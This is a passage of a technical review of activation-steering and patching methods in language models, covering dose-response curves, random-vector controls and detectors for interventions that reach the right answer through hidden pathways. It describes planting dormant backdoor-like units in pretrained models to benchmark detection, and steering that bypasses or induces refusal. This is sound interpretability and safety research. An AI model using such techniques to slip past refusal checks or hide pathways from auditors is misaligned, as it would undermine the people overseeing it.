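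This is a single-author study of models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and an automated AI system wrote the advance plans, built the tools, ran the experiments and scored the results. Pinto reports errors that this process missed, including a "length-controlled" score that still varied with length. Only the chat prompt included an instruction to comply, so the agent format may not be the only cause of the shifts. Other researchers can refit the midpoints from the released records, but they would have to rerun the models to check the outputs. The finding that one ratio cannot separate potency from efficacy is more reliable than the individual shifts, because it follows from the algebra.

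### Curves that rise and fall

The four-parameter curve assumes that the effect levels off. Normalization eventually makes the output of a strongly steered model level off too, but the text often breaks down well before that. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, pirate talk, deception and imitations of Marie Curie, at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the replies. Expression of the target trait peaked at low or moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout, even while the trait was still getting stronger.

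A few formatting habits kept improving at higher strengths, so no single strength is best for every behaviour. The study is less clear about which behaviours are easiest to steer. In its description of the curves, character types and formatting habits have the highest peaks, but in its table of average scores, personality traits rank first at 90.8, compared with 67.1 for character types.

When a vector's effect follows an inverted U, a test at one strength can make it look useless, effective or harmful, depending on whether that strength is too low, near the peak or beyond it. Effects don't always follow this order. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested a vector meant to make an agent use tools more readily. Without steering, the agent used no tools in 38% of 50 scenarios. At a strength of 2, this rose to 58%, so the vector seemed to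 do the opposite of what the researchers intended. At a strength of 3, it fell to 26%, and the agent averaged 4.26 tool calls per scenario. The paper calls this a phase transition and reports unstable formatting as the behaviour changed. Three strengths are too few to show how abrupt the change is.

Steering that breaks a model can also look like success. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, which they measured by how often a model chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion. Qwen 3 32B did so 84% of the time. They showed each question with its two answers in both orders, so a broken model that always chose the first answer would score 50%. Its sycophancy would appear to fall by 34 percentage points, more than the 21 points they achieved with a vector built to reduce it. They therefore flag settings where the rate falls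 to about 50% and the logit difference approaches that of random vectors.

A drop after the peak can occur because the model switches to another coherent behavior or because its output breaks down. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) illustrates both cases with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many candidate concepts. One feature in Gemma 2 2B seemed to represent the model's habit of pointing out that it is an AI. At a strength of −200, these disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of replies, while replies in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. The vocabulary stayed as varied as before, so the model had switched to another coherent way of talking. In Qwen3 1.7B, steering a different feature first increased the use of philosophical words, but they almost disappeared at the highest strength,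 where 89% of the outputs were loops or nonsense.

Common checks for broken text can miss such damage because they mainly detect very short replies and repeated words. For a third feature, they flagged none of 96 replies at a strength where the vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal. Only 12 of those replies passed a stricter test for repeated phrases and varied wording, compared with 89 without steering. Removing broken replies before scoring, as *Look Before You Steer* does, is also a problem because the score at high strengths then describes only the replies that remain. Researchers should plot the share of intact replies next to the effect.

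### How far a usable range extends

If the effect and the damage both grow with strength, the choice of strength depends on how much damage is acceptable. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) choose the setting with the most trait expression among those that keep at least 90% of normal coherence. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) instead limits the loss of ability. Raj tried strengths from −2 to 2 for seven behaviours in four models, with limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. For each limit, Raj selected the strength with the largest effect among those whose loss on each of three ability tests stayed within it. To allow for chance, the upper end of the 95% interval for each loss also had to stay within the limit. Raj then tested the selected strengths on new questions.

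With a limit of 1 point, the rule selected no steering in 32 of 56 cases. Of the other 24 settings, only 9 still had a clear effect and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings did. The average effect was nearly the same on the questions used for selection (0.125) and the new ones (0.124). Most failures came from the ability tests, and Raj notes that some of those at the 1-point limit may reflect small samples.

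A range chosen this way holds only for what the researcher measured. At the settings selected under the 3-point limit, scores on a mathematics test outside the original three fell by 10 points on average, although the drop was clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. The direction of the effect could also change when models wrote full answers instead of answering multiple-choice questions, as they had in the main experiment. With full answers, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4.

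### Random vectors of the same length

Any large enough push can change what a model does, so researchers compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. Kelkar and colleagues compared vectors for the roles of skeptic, devil's advocate and judge with ten random ones. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) made the same comparison for a vector that switches a model between English and Chinese.

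| Experiment | Readout | Chosen vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Gemma 2 27B | Change in logit difference | −0.52 to −0.71 | −0.15 ± 0.15 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 3 32B | Change in logit difference | −1.70 to −2.27 | −0.76 ± 0.91 |
| English to Chinese, Qwen 3.5 2B | Share of Chinese characters | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Chinese to English, Qwen 3.5 2B | Share of Chinese characters | 0.001 | 0.866 |

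(The figures after ± are standard deviations across the ten random vectors.)

The language result is hard to explain as general disruption, since random vectors left the language almost unchanged. The sycophancy result is similar in Gemma, where the role vectors were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Qwen they were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond it, and the average random vector produced between a third and almost half of their effect. The purpose-built vector did no better by this measure, with an effect of −1.97 compared with −1.10 ± 0.83 for random vectors at the same strength. Without the random-vector control, Qwen's result would have looked stronger than Gemma's because its raw effects were larger.

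The random-vector control has to cover every strength and layer the researcher uses, because random vectors can be harmless in one setting and disruptive in another. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 at 32. The outcome was 23.7 and 33.9 points higher with the chosen vector than with the random one at those strengths, but the study used only one random vector. Srivastav found that random vectors partly changed the language in the late layers of Llama 3.2 1B.

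Beating random vectors is also a fairly easy test to pass. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given vector, and vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore adjusted the strength of each vector so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. After this adjustment, none of 320 random vectors matched the effect of a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B.

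A stricter set of 320 controls used the same pairs of examples as the real vector but randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as positive. Four of these controls had a larger effect than the real vector, so it failed the test set in advance. But all four pointed in a similar direction to the real vector, with cosines above 0.80 (1 means the same direction), because random swapping often leaves much of the original direction in place. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the real vector isn't specific.

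Raj used both kinds of control and found average effects close to zero, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors. Vectors built by random swapping point against the real vector as often as along it, so their effects cancel in the average, and the spread of individual results is more informative.

A vector that clearly beats these controls may still not act on the behaviour its name suggests. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) scaled steering effects against five random vectors and found an average of 4.94 with the original answer labels but about 0 with the labels reversed. The effect would have stayed the same if the vector acted only on the meaning of the answers, and reversed if it acted only on the labels. A result near zero suggests that the vector acts on both, or that it fails in the reversed format. Testing more strengths with the original labels would not have revealed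 this drop.

### What moves a midpoint

Sweeps and controls can show that a vector has a specific effect over a certain range of strengths and that this range differs between settings, but not why it differs. In the worked example, an early component might double the push in the agent setting before it reaches the component that responds to it, or the push might arrive unchanged at a component that needs only half as much. Both give d²/(d² + 25) at every strength, so only the downstream states could distinguish them, as with the toy networks A and C.

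Pinto made some of these measurements. The residual stream in the agent setting was only 86% to 91% as long as in chat, so a fixed push was relatively larger there. That should have lowered every midpoint, but Llama's rose. A unit of strength also moved Llama's downstream activations about 19% further in the agent setting, and the unsteered activations already lay further along the steering direction in one setting than in the other. Both differences should also have lowered Llama's midpoint.

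A change in the model's own refusal signal could also explain the shifts. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that adding tools to harmful requests weakened activation along the refusal direction in four of five models, though this explained only part of their behaviour. A weaker signal should make refusal easier to bypass and harder to induce. Pinto's bypass results for OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B fit this, but inducing refusal took less strength in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma, rather than more. It clearly took more only in Llama, the one model where *Behavior Beyond Text* found no weakening. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and partly different models, but it gives little support to a single explanation for all the shifts.

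To test whether the agent format causes the shift, Pinto planned to edit the format while keeping the task the same, but cancelled the experiment when preliminary checks failed. Even a positive result would not have identified the components involved. To find them, researchers could patch individual activations from the chat run into the agent run and repeat the sweep to see whether any patch returns the midpoint to its chat value.

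## Whether the path exposes a right answer reached by the wrong mechanism

A patch can produce the expected result through a part of the network that does nothing on ordinary inputs. So if patching one activation from the chat run returned Llama's midpoint to its chat value, that activation would seem to be responsible for the shift but might not be. If a sweep could reveal when a patch succeeds through the wrong mechanism, that would be a strong reason to prefer it to an endpoint test.

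### A dormant pathway in three units

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a small network that copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden units hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. It ignores the first unit, and the second is always 0, so only the third carries information to the output.

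Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. Replacing the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching instead along the direction that mixes the first two units equally gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third unit has not changed. The first unit, which the output ignores, differs by 4 between the two runs, and the patch added half of that difference to the second unit, which is normally dormant.

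Raising the strength in steps does not reveal the wrong mechanism, because both patches give an output of 1 + 4α at every strength α. They differ only inside the network, where the second unit rises to 2α under one patch and stays at 0 under the other.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. The model has to track which of the two names comes first, and attention heads pass this information along the residual stream. The MLP in layer 8 lies between those heads but seems to play no part, since patching all of it slightly strengthened the original answer. Yet when they used DAS to find a single direction inside this MLP, patching along it removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the two names. The effect fell to 13.5% when they deleted the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, even though that part can't affect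 the answer by itself. In a comparable test, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

They expect such directions to be common because this MLP's output matrix discards at least 2,304 of its 3,072 input dimensions, so activations can differ between prompts along many directions without affecting the MLP's output. They even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction need not come from training.

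### The dispute over whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that this geometry will be common but deny that it is an illusion. Natural activations vary in many directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may also contain an ignored part. They apply the deletion test to the third unit of the toy network, which carries the signal. The patch then moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct explanation.

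This calculation follows Wu and colleagues in not rescaling what was left of the direction to unit length. With rescaling, patching along either the third unit or the dormant direction gives the full 5, because the output depends on only one combination of the units and both directions leave that same combination. The test therefore can't distinguish the two routes in the toy network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the output matrix uses hundreds of combinations.

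Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from real models weak. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A large fall in the logit difference can mean little, because lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had also run a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it might have learned only to return one answer. In their original paper, they had already defended the low rate of changed answers, arguing that several components often share a signal and that shifting half of the logit difference is a lot for one component.

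The disagreement is partly about what counts as a unit of explanation. Rotating the axes of the toy network's hidden layer makes the "dormant" direction the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept this but argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix MLPs with the residual stream, which have different functions. They also accept that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out, but think this is unlikely to happen in every MLP between two communicating components.

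### Why swapping coordinates leaves the natural range

Satchel Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examine how often interventions create unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, so that (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that for every shape except a box aligned with the swapped coordinates, some pair of natural activations will produce an unnatural one in this way. In real models, they found that difference-of-means patches, DAS and sparse autoencoder reconstructions all shifted activations away from the natural distribution.

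Many shifts away from a network's normal activations are harmless. If a shift is in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer, that layer's output is exactly the same. If later layers use only the sign of a variable, a swap can combine values that never occur together without affecting the answer. Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. A result obtained with an unnatural activation may be acceptable evidence that a direction can control the output, but poor evidence that the network normally uses that direction.

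Grant and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a network of three hidden units that outputs A if any unit is active and B otherwise. One type of natural A input activates the first unit, the other type activates the second, and no natural input activates the third. When they add the average difference between A and B activations to one type of B activation, the output changes to A, but only because the addition activates the third unit.

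We can compare this patch with full swaps from the two types of A input by increasing the strength of each in steps and dividing the output at each step by its final value.

| Strength α | Average difference (third unit) | Swap from A, type 1 (first unit) | Swap from A, type 2 (second unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
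| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two natural routes have different curves, and the unnatural route has exactly the same curve as one of them. A researcher who sorted these patches by their curves would group a patch that succeeds through the wrong mechanism with one that succeeds through the right one.

An unnatural activation can also cause errors in untested contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal of 0.8 never produces a third answer, C, on natural inputs, but it does after the patch. A patch that passed every test without that signal would therefore fail when the signal is present.

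As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training. They average natural activations that have the variable values the patched activation should have, and penalise the patched activation's distance from this average. With a small penalty, DAS on Alpaca kept its accuracy while the patched activations moved closer to natural ones. On artificial data, the penalty also helped alignments transfer to new classes. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful shifts, and they say they have no principled way to tell the two apart.

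### Planting pathways whose effect is known

A method for telling genuine successes from right answers reached by the wrong mechanism is hard to test, because in a real network nobody knows which successes are genuine. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding their own hidden pathways to pretrained models. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. One task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

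Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

Here x is the input to a later MLP at the final token, u is a direction, and b is a threshold just above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is inactive on all benchmark prompts, so it leaves the model's answers to them unchanged. It becomes active only if an intervention moves x further along u than any of those prompts do. Each configuration with a hidden pathway had 24 such units, some of which pushed towards the answer the researcher would expect.

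In three versions, individual neurons reveal the pathway. The planted units are new neurons that are normally silent, or they drive one existing neuron, or 64 of them, outside the usual range. In the fourth version, they drive 128 neurons but keep each one within its own range, so only the combination is unusual. (A height of 190 cm and a weight of 45 kg are both ordinary, but not in the same person.)

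Liu and Chen labeled an intervention by running it again with the pathways switched off. They counted it as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the expected answer in the first run and the answer flipped in the second.

### Clamping the neurons downstream

Their detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), does not use these labels. For each later MLP neuron, they record its range at the final token in natural runs that end in the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while forcing every neuron to stay within its range, and measure how much of the decision disappears:

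HPC = max(0, M − M′) / typical natural margin

M is the logit difference in favour of the answer that the intervention produced, and M′ is the same difference after clamping. If M is 4, M′ is 1 and the typical margin on natural prompts is 3, the score is 1, because clamping reduced the difference by one typical margin.

The scores below compare HPC with the distance between the inserted activation and nearby natural activations. Each is an AUROC, the chance that a wrong-mechanism success ranks above a genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

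| Task and model | Distance, visible pathways | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Projection and clamping, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He/she, GPT-2 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| He/she, Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| He/she, Pythia-6.9B | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| He/she, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
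| Is/are, GPT-2 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Is/are, Pythia-1.4B | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Is/are, Pythia-6.9B | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Is/are, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

(The distance here is to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural activations. The last column first moves the downstream activations onto a similar surface.)

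On the he/she task, the two distances to nearby natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and type of pathway, so the successes that used the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change to the activations alter the decision, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. When failed interventions are included, distance scores 0.53 to 0.84 at finding interventions that depend mainly on a planted pathway, but researchers mostly draw conclusions from the successes.

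This counts against rules that judge a patch by its endpoint. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, labels a patch "pernicious" if the patched activation is far from natural ones and the patch changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference. Any patch that flips the answer passes the 10% threshold, so distance alone determines which successful patches get the label. The library uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. In Liu and Chen's tests, a version of this measure scored from 0.28 to 0.82.

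The scores of 0.82 to 1.00 for clamping are an upper bound, as Liu and Chen say, because the visible pathways push neurons outside their ranges, which is what the detector tests for, and because clamping a silent planted unit amounts to switching it off. The averages also hide variation. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions from all configurations, clamping scored only 0.68 to 0.77 for GPT-2 on the he/she task.

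In-range pathways are the harder test, and clamping alone scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Projection raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, except for Qwen2.5-7B on the he/she task, where no method was reliably better than chance.

### What training a direction finds

The benchmark also tests DAS when a hidden pathway is available. The next table gives the share of DAS successes in which a visible planted pathway supplied more than half the margin.

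| Model | He/she | Is/are |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the he/she task, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions relied mainly on the planted pathways. DAS searches for the direction that changes the answer most reliably, and here that direction usually worked through those pathways. These figures don't estimate how often interventions succeed this way in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen made the pathways strong enough that a modest overshoot changed the logit difference by about 3.

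Wrong-mechanism successes are still a serious problem for judging by the endpoint. Liu and Chen restricted the alignment map to a single straight direction and tested it on prompt pairs they had not used in training. These are the usual safeguards against an overly flexible alignment, but neither prevented the wrong-mechanism successes. More full-strength swaps of the same kind would have produced more of these successes.

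Favouring natural states has a problem too, because an inserted activation can be close to natural ones and still trigger a hidden pathway. Curved routes like those of Wurgaft and colleagues might trigger fewer hidden pathways, but Liu and Chen did not test them, and a researcher would have to check the later layers to find out. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen retrained DAS with a penalty for unnatural downstream activations. On the he/she task with visible pathways, the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, while the share of successes that relied mainly on the pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%.

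The penalty worked only when DAS could still reach the model's own mechanism. In another test, Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the 32 directions in which the activations varied most and the direction it had found in the original model. The penalty made this restricted DAS succeed less often, but at least 92% of its remaining he/she successes still depended mainly on visible pathways.

### What turns up in unmodified models

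To see whether real models have such pathways, Liu and Chen looked for successes with an HPC score above 1 in the four original models. With full patches, difference-of-means patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 for every model and task. They also ran restricted DAS with fewer directions excluded. In Pythia-6.9B, when they excluded only the main direction of variation and the one DAS had found, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes scored above 1. The model's own signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

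Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one main direction excluded, 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes on the is/are task scored above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the he/she task. All of these cases occurred at the final token, where full patches produced none. The neurons involved are active on natural prompts, but the intervention pushed them outside their usual ranges.

Liu and Chen treat these only as candidates, because without planted pathways there is no label to check them against. Clamping can also trigger self-repair in later layers, which distorts the score. The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about visible pathways, because in the models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. The score also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it could miss a pathway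 that runs through attention.

### Checking what later computation does with a change

Clamping tests whether downstream activity is normal. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) instead test whether the model uses an edited value correctly. They trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal value for this bit without changing the written text.

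If the model uses the edited value, it should apply the next move to that value. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so in 80% of cases with one set of moves and 91% with another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move also changed the model's prediction to match, which would not happen if the edit merely pushed the model towards one answer. This test is stricter than checking the answer, but it requires a task with a known rule for what should happen next.

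A steering vector built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads produced the target state in 64.3% of cases on the first set of moves, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that store the bit. The two interventions therefore changed the activation in very different ways, although later layers might still turn one change into the other.

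Researchers can also trace an intervention through a model's successive steps. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* with models that reason in a series of six internal vectors instead of written text. They set one vector to zero, let the remaining steps run, and measured how much the probabilities for the correct answer had changed at each later step. The strongest effects usually passed from one step to the next in models that reason in text, but in models that reason in vectors they often skipped steps, sometimes going straight from an early step to the last one.

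This sequence of states occurs within a single run of the model, unlike the points of a strength sweep, which come from separate runs. It shows where an effect travels, but not whether the model would normally use that route. A vector of zeros may never occur in ordinary reasoning, so inserting one could itself activate a hidden pathway. The apparent path also depends on the readout method. On yes/no questions where repeated sampling gave both answers, scoring the two answers directly suggested that the model had settled on one early, but a separate probe prompt showed support for both until the last step.

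### What a test based on strength would need

Liu and Chen's detector uses downstream states at a single intervention strength. They varied the strength of many interventions, up to five times the average difference between classes, but drew only one random strength for each and did not score any dose–response curves. No published study appears to have tested whether such a curve can identify interventions that produce the right answer by the wrong mechanism.

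Some researchers use the response curve to judge whether an intervention has a reliable effect. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of visual features, treats a response that rises at every step as a sign of a good feature. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) cites small effects and the lack of a steady response as reasons to draw no conclusion about whether a direction affects a model's wrong answers. The dormant route in Makelov and colleagues' network would pass such a test, because its curve is exactly straight.

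The closest work, by Shih and colleagues, compares only two steering strengths. They steered Qwen at one layer to put verbs in the past tense, and Llama at one layer to translate English into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the change the task normally causes at that layer. These vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of patching in the final token's natural activations at that layer and all later ones. Shrinking the vectors to natural length cut the effects to 0.7% and 1.7%. Inserting the natural activation at that layer alone also did almost nothing, so the steering can't have worked by restoring that activation.

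However, the drop alone does not show that the mechanism is different. If the effect were proportional to strength, it would be 54% divided by 77, or 0.7%, in Qwen, which matches the measured value, and about 3% in Llama. A vector that acted weakly through the model's normal mechanism could give a similar result.

A proper test could start from Liu and Chen's benchmark and run every intervention at a series of strengths, with the planted pathways on and off. The resulting curve would have to separate wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones better than the endpoint and the final strength do. The comparison includes final strength because stronger interventions are more likely to activate a planted unit, so a detector given the curve could do well by relying on strength alone.

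The test would also need curves from unmodified models for comparison, because many ordinary neurons, like a planted unit, switch on at a threshold and bend the curve there. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that a component's interaction with the rest of the network, which grows with the distance of the patch, can also change the shape of the curve.

Repeating the clamping at every strength is more promising. Suppose the answer flips at α = 0.6, and the curves with and without clamping separate only at 0.8. The model's normal mechanism may then be enough to flip the answer, even if a hidden pathway supplies most of the margin at full strength. If the answer never flips with clamping, the success probably depends on unusual activity at every strength. An endpoint test with clamping could also distinguish these two cases, but it would not show that an intervention at 0.7 avoids the pathway.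 A detector that misses in-range pathways at full strength is also unlikely to find them at lower strengths.
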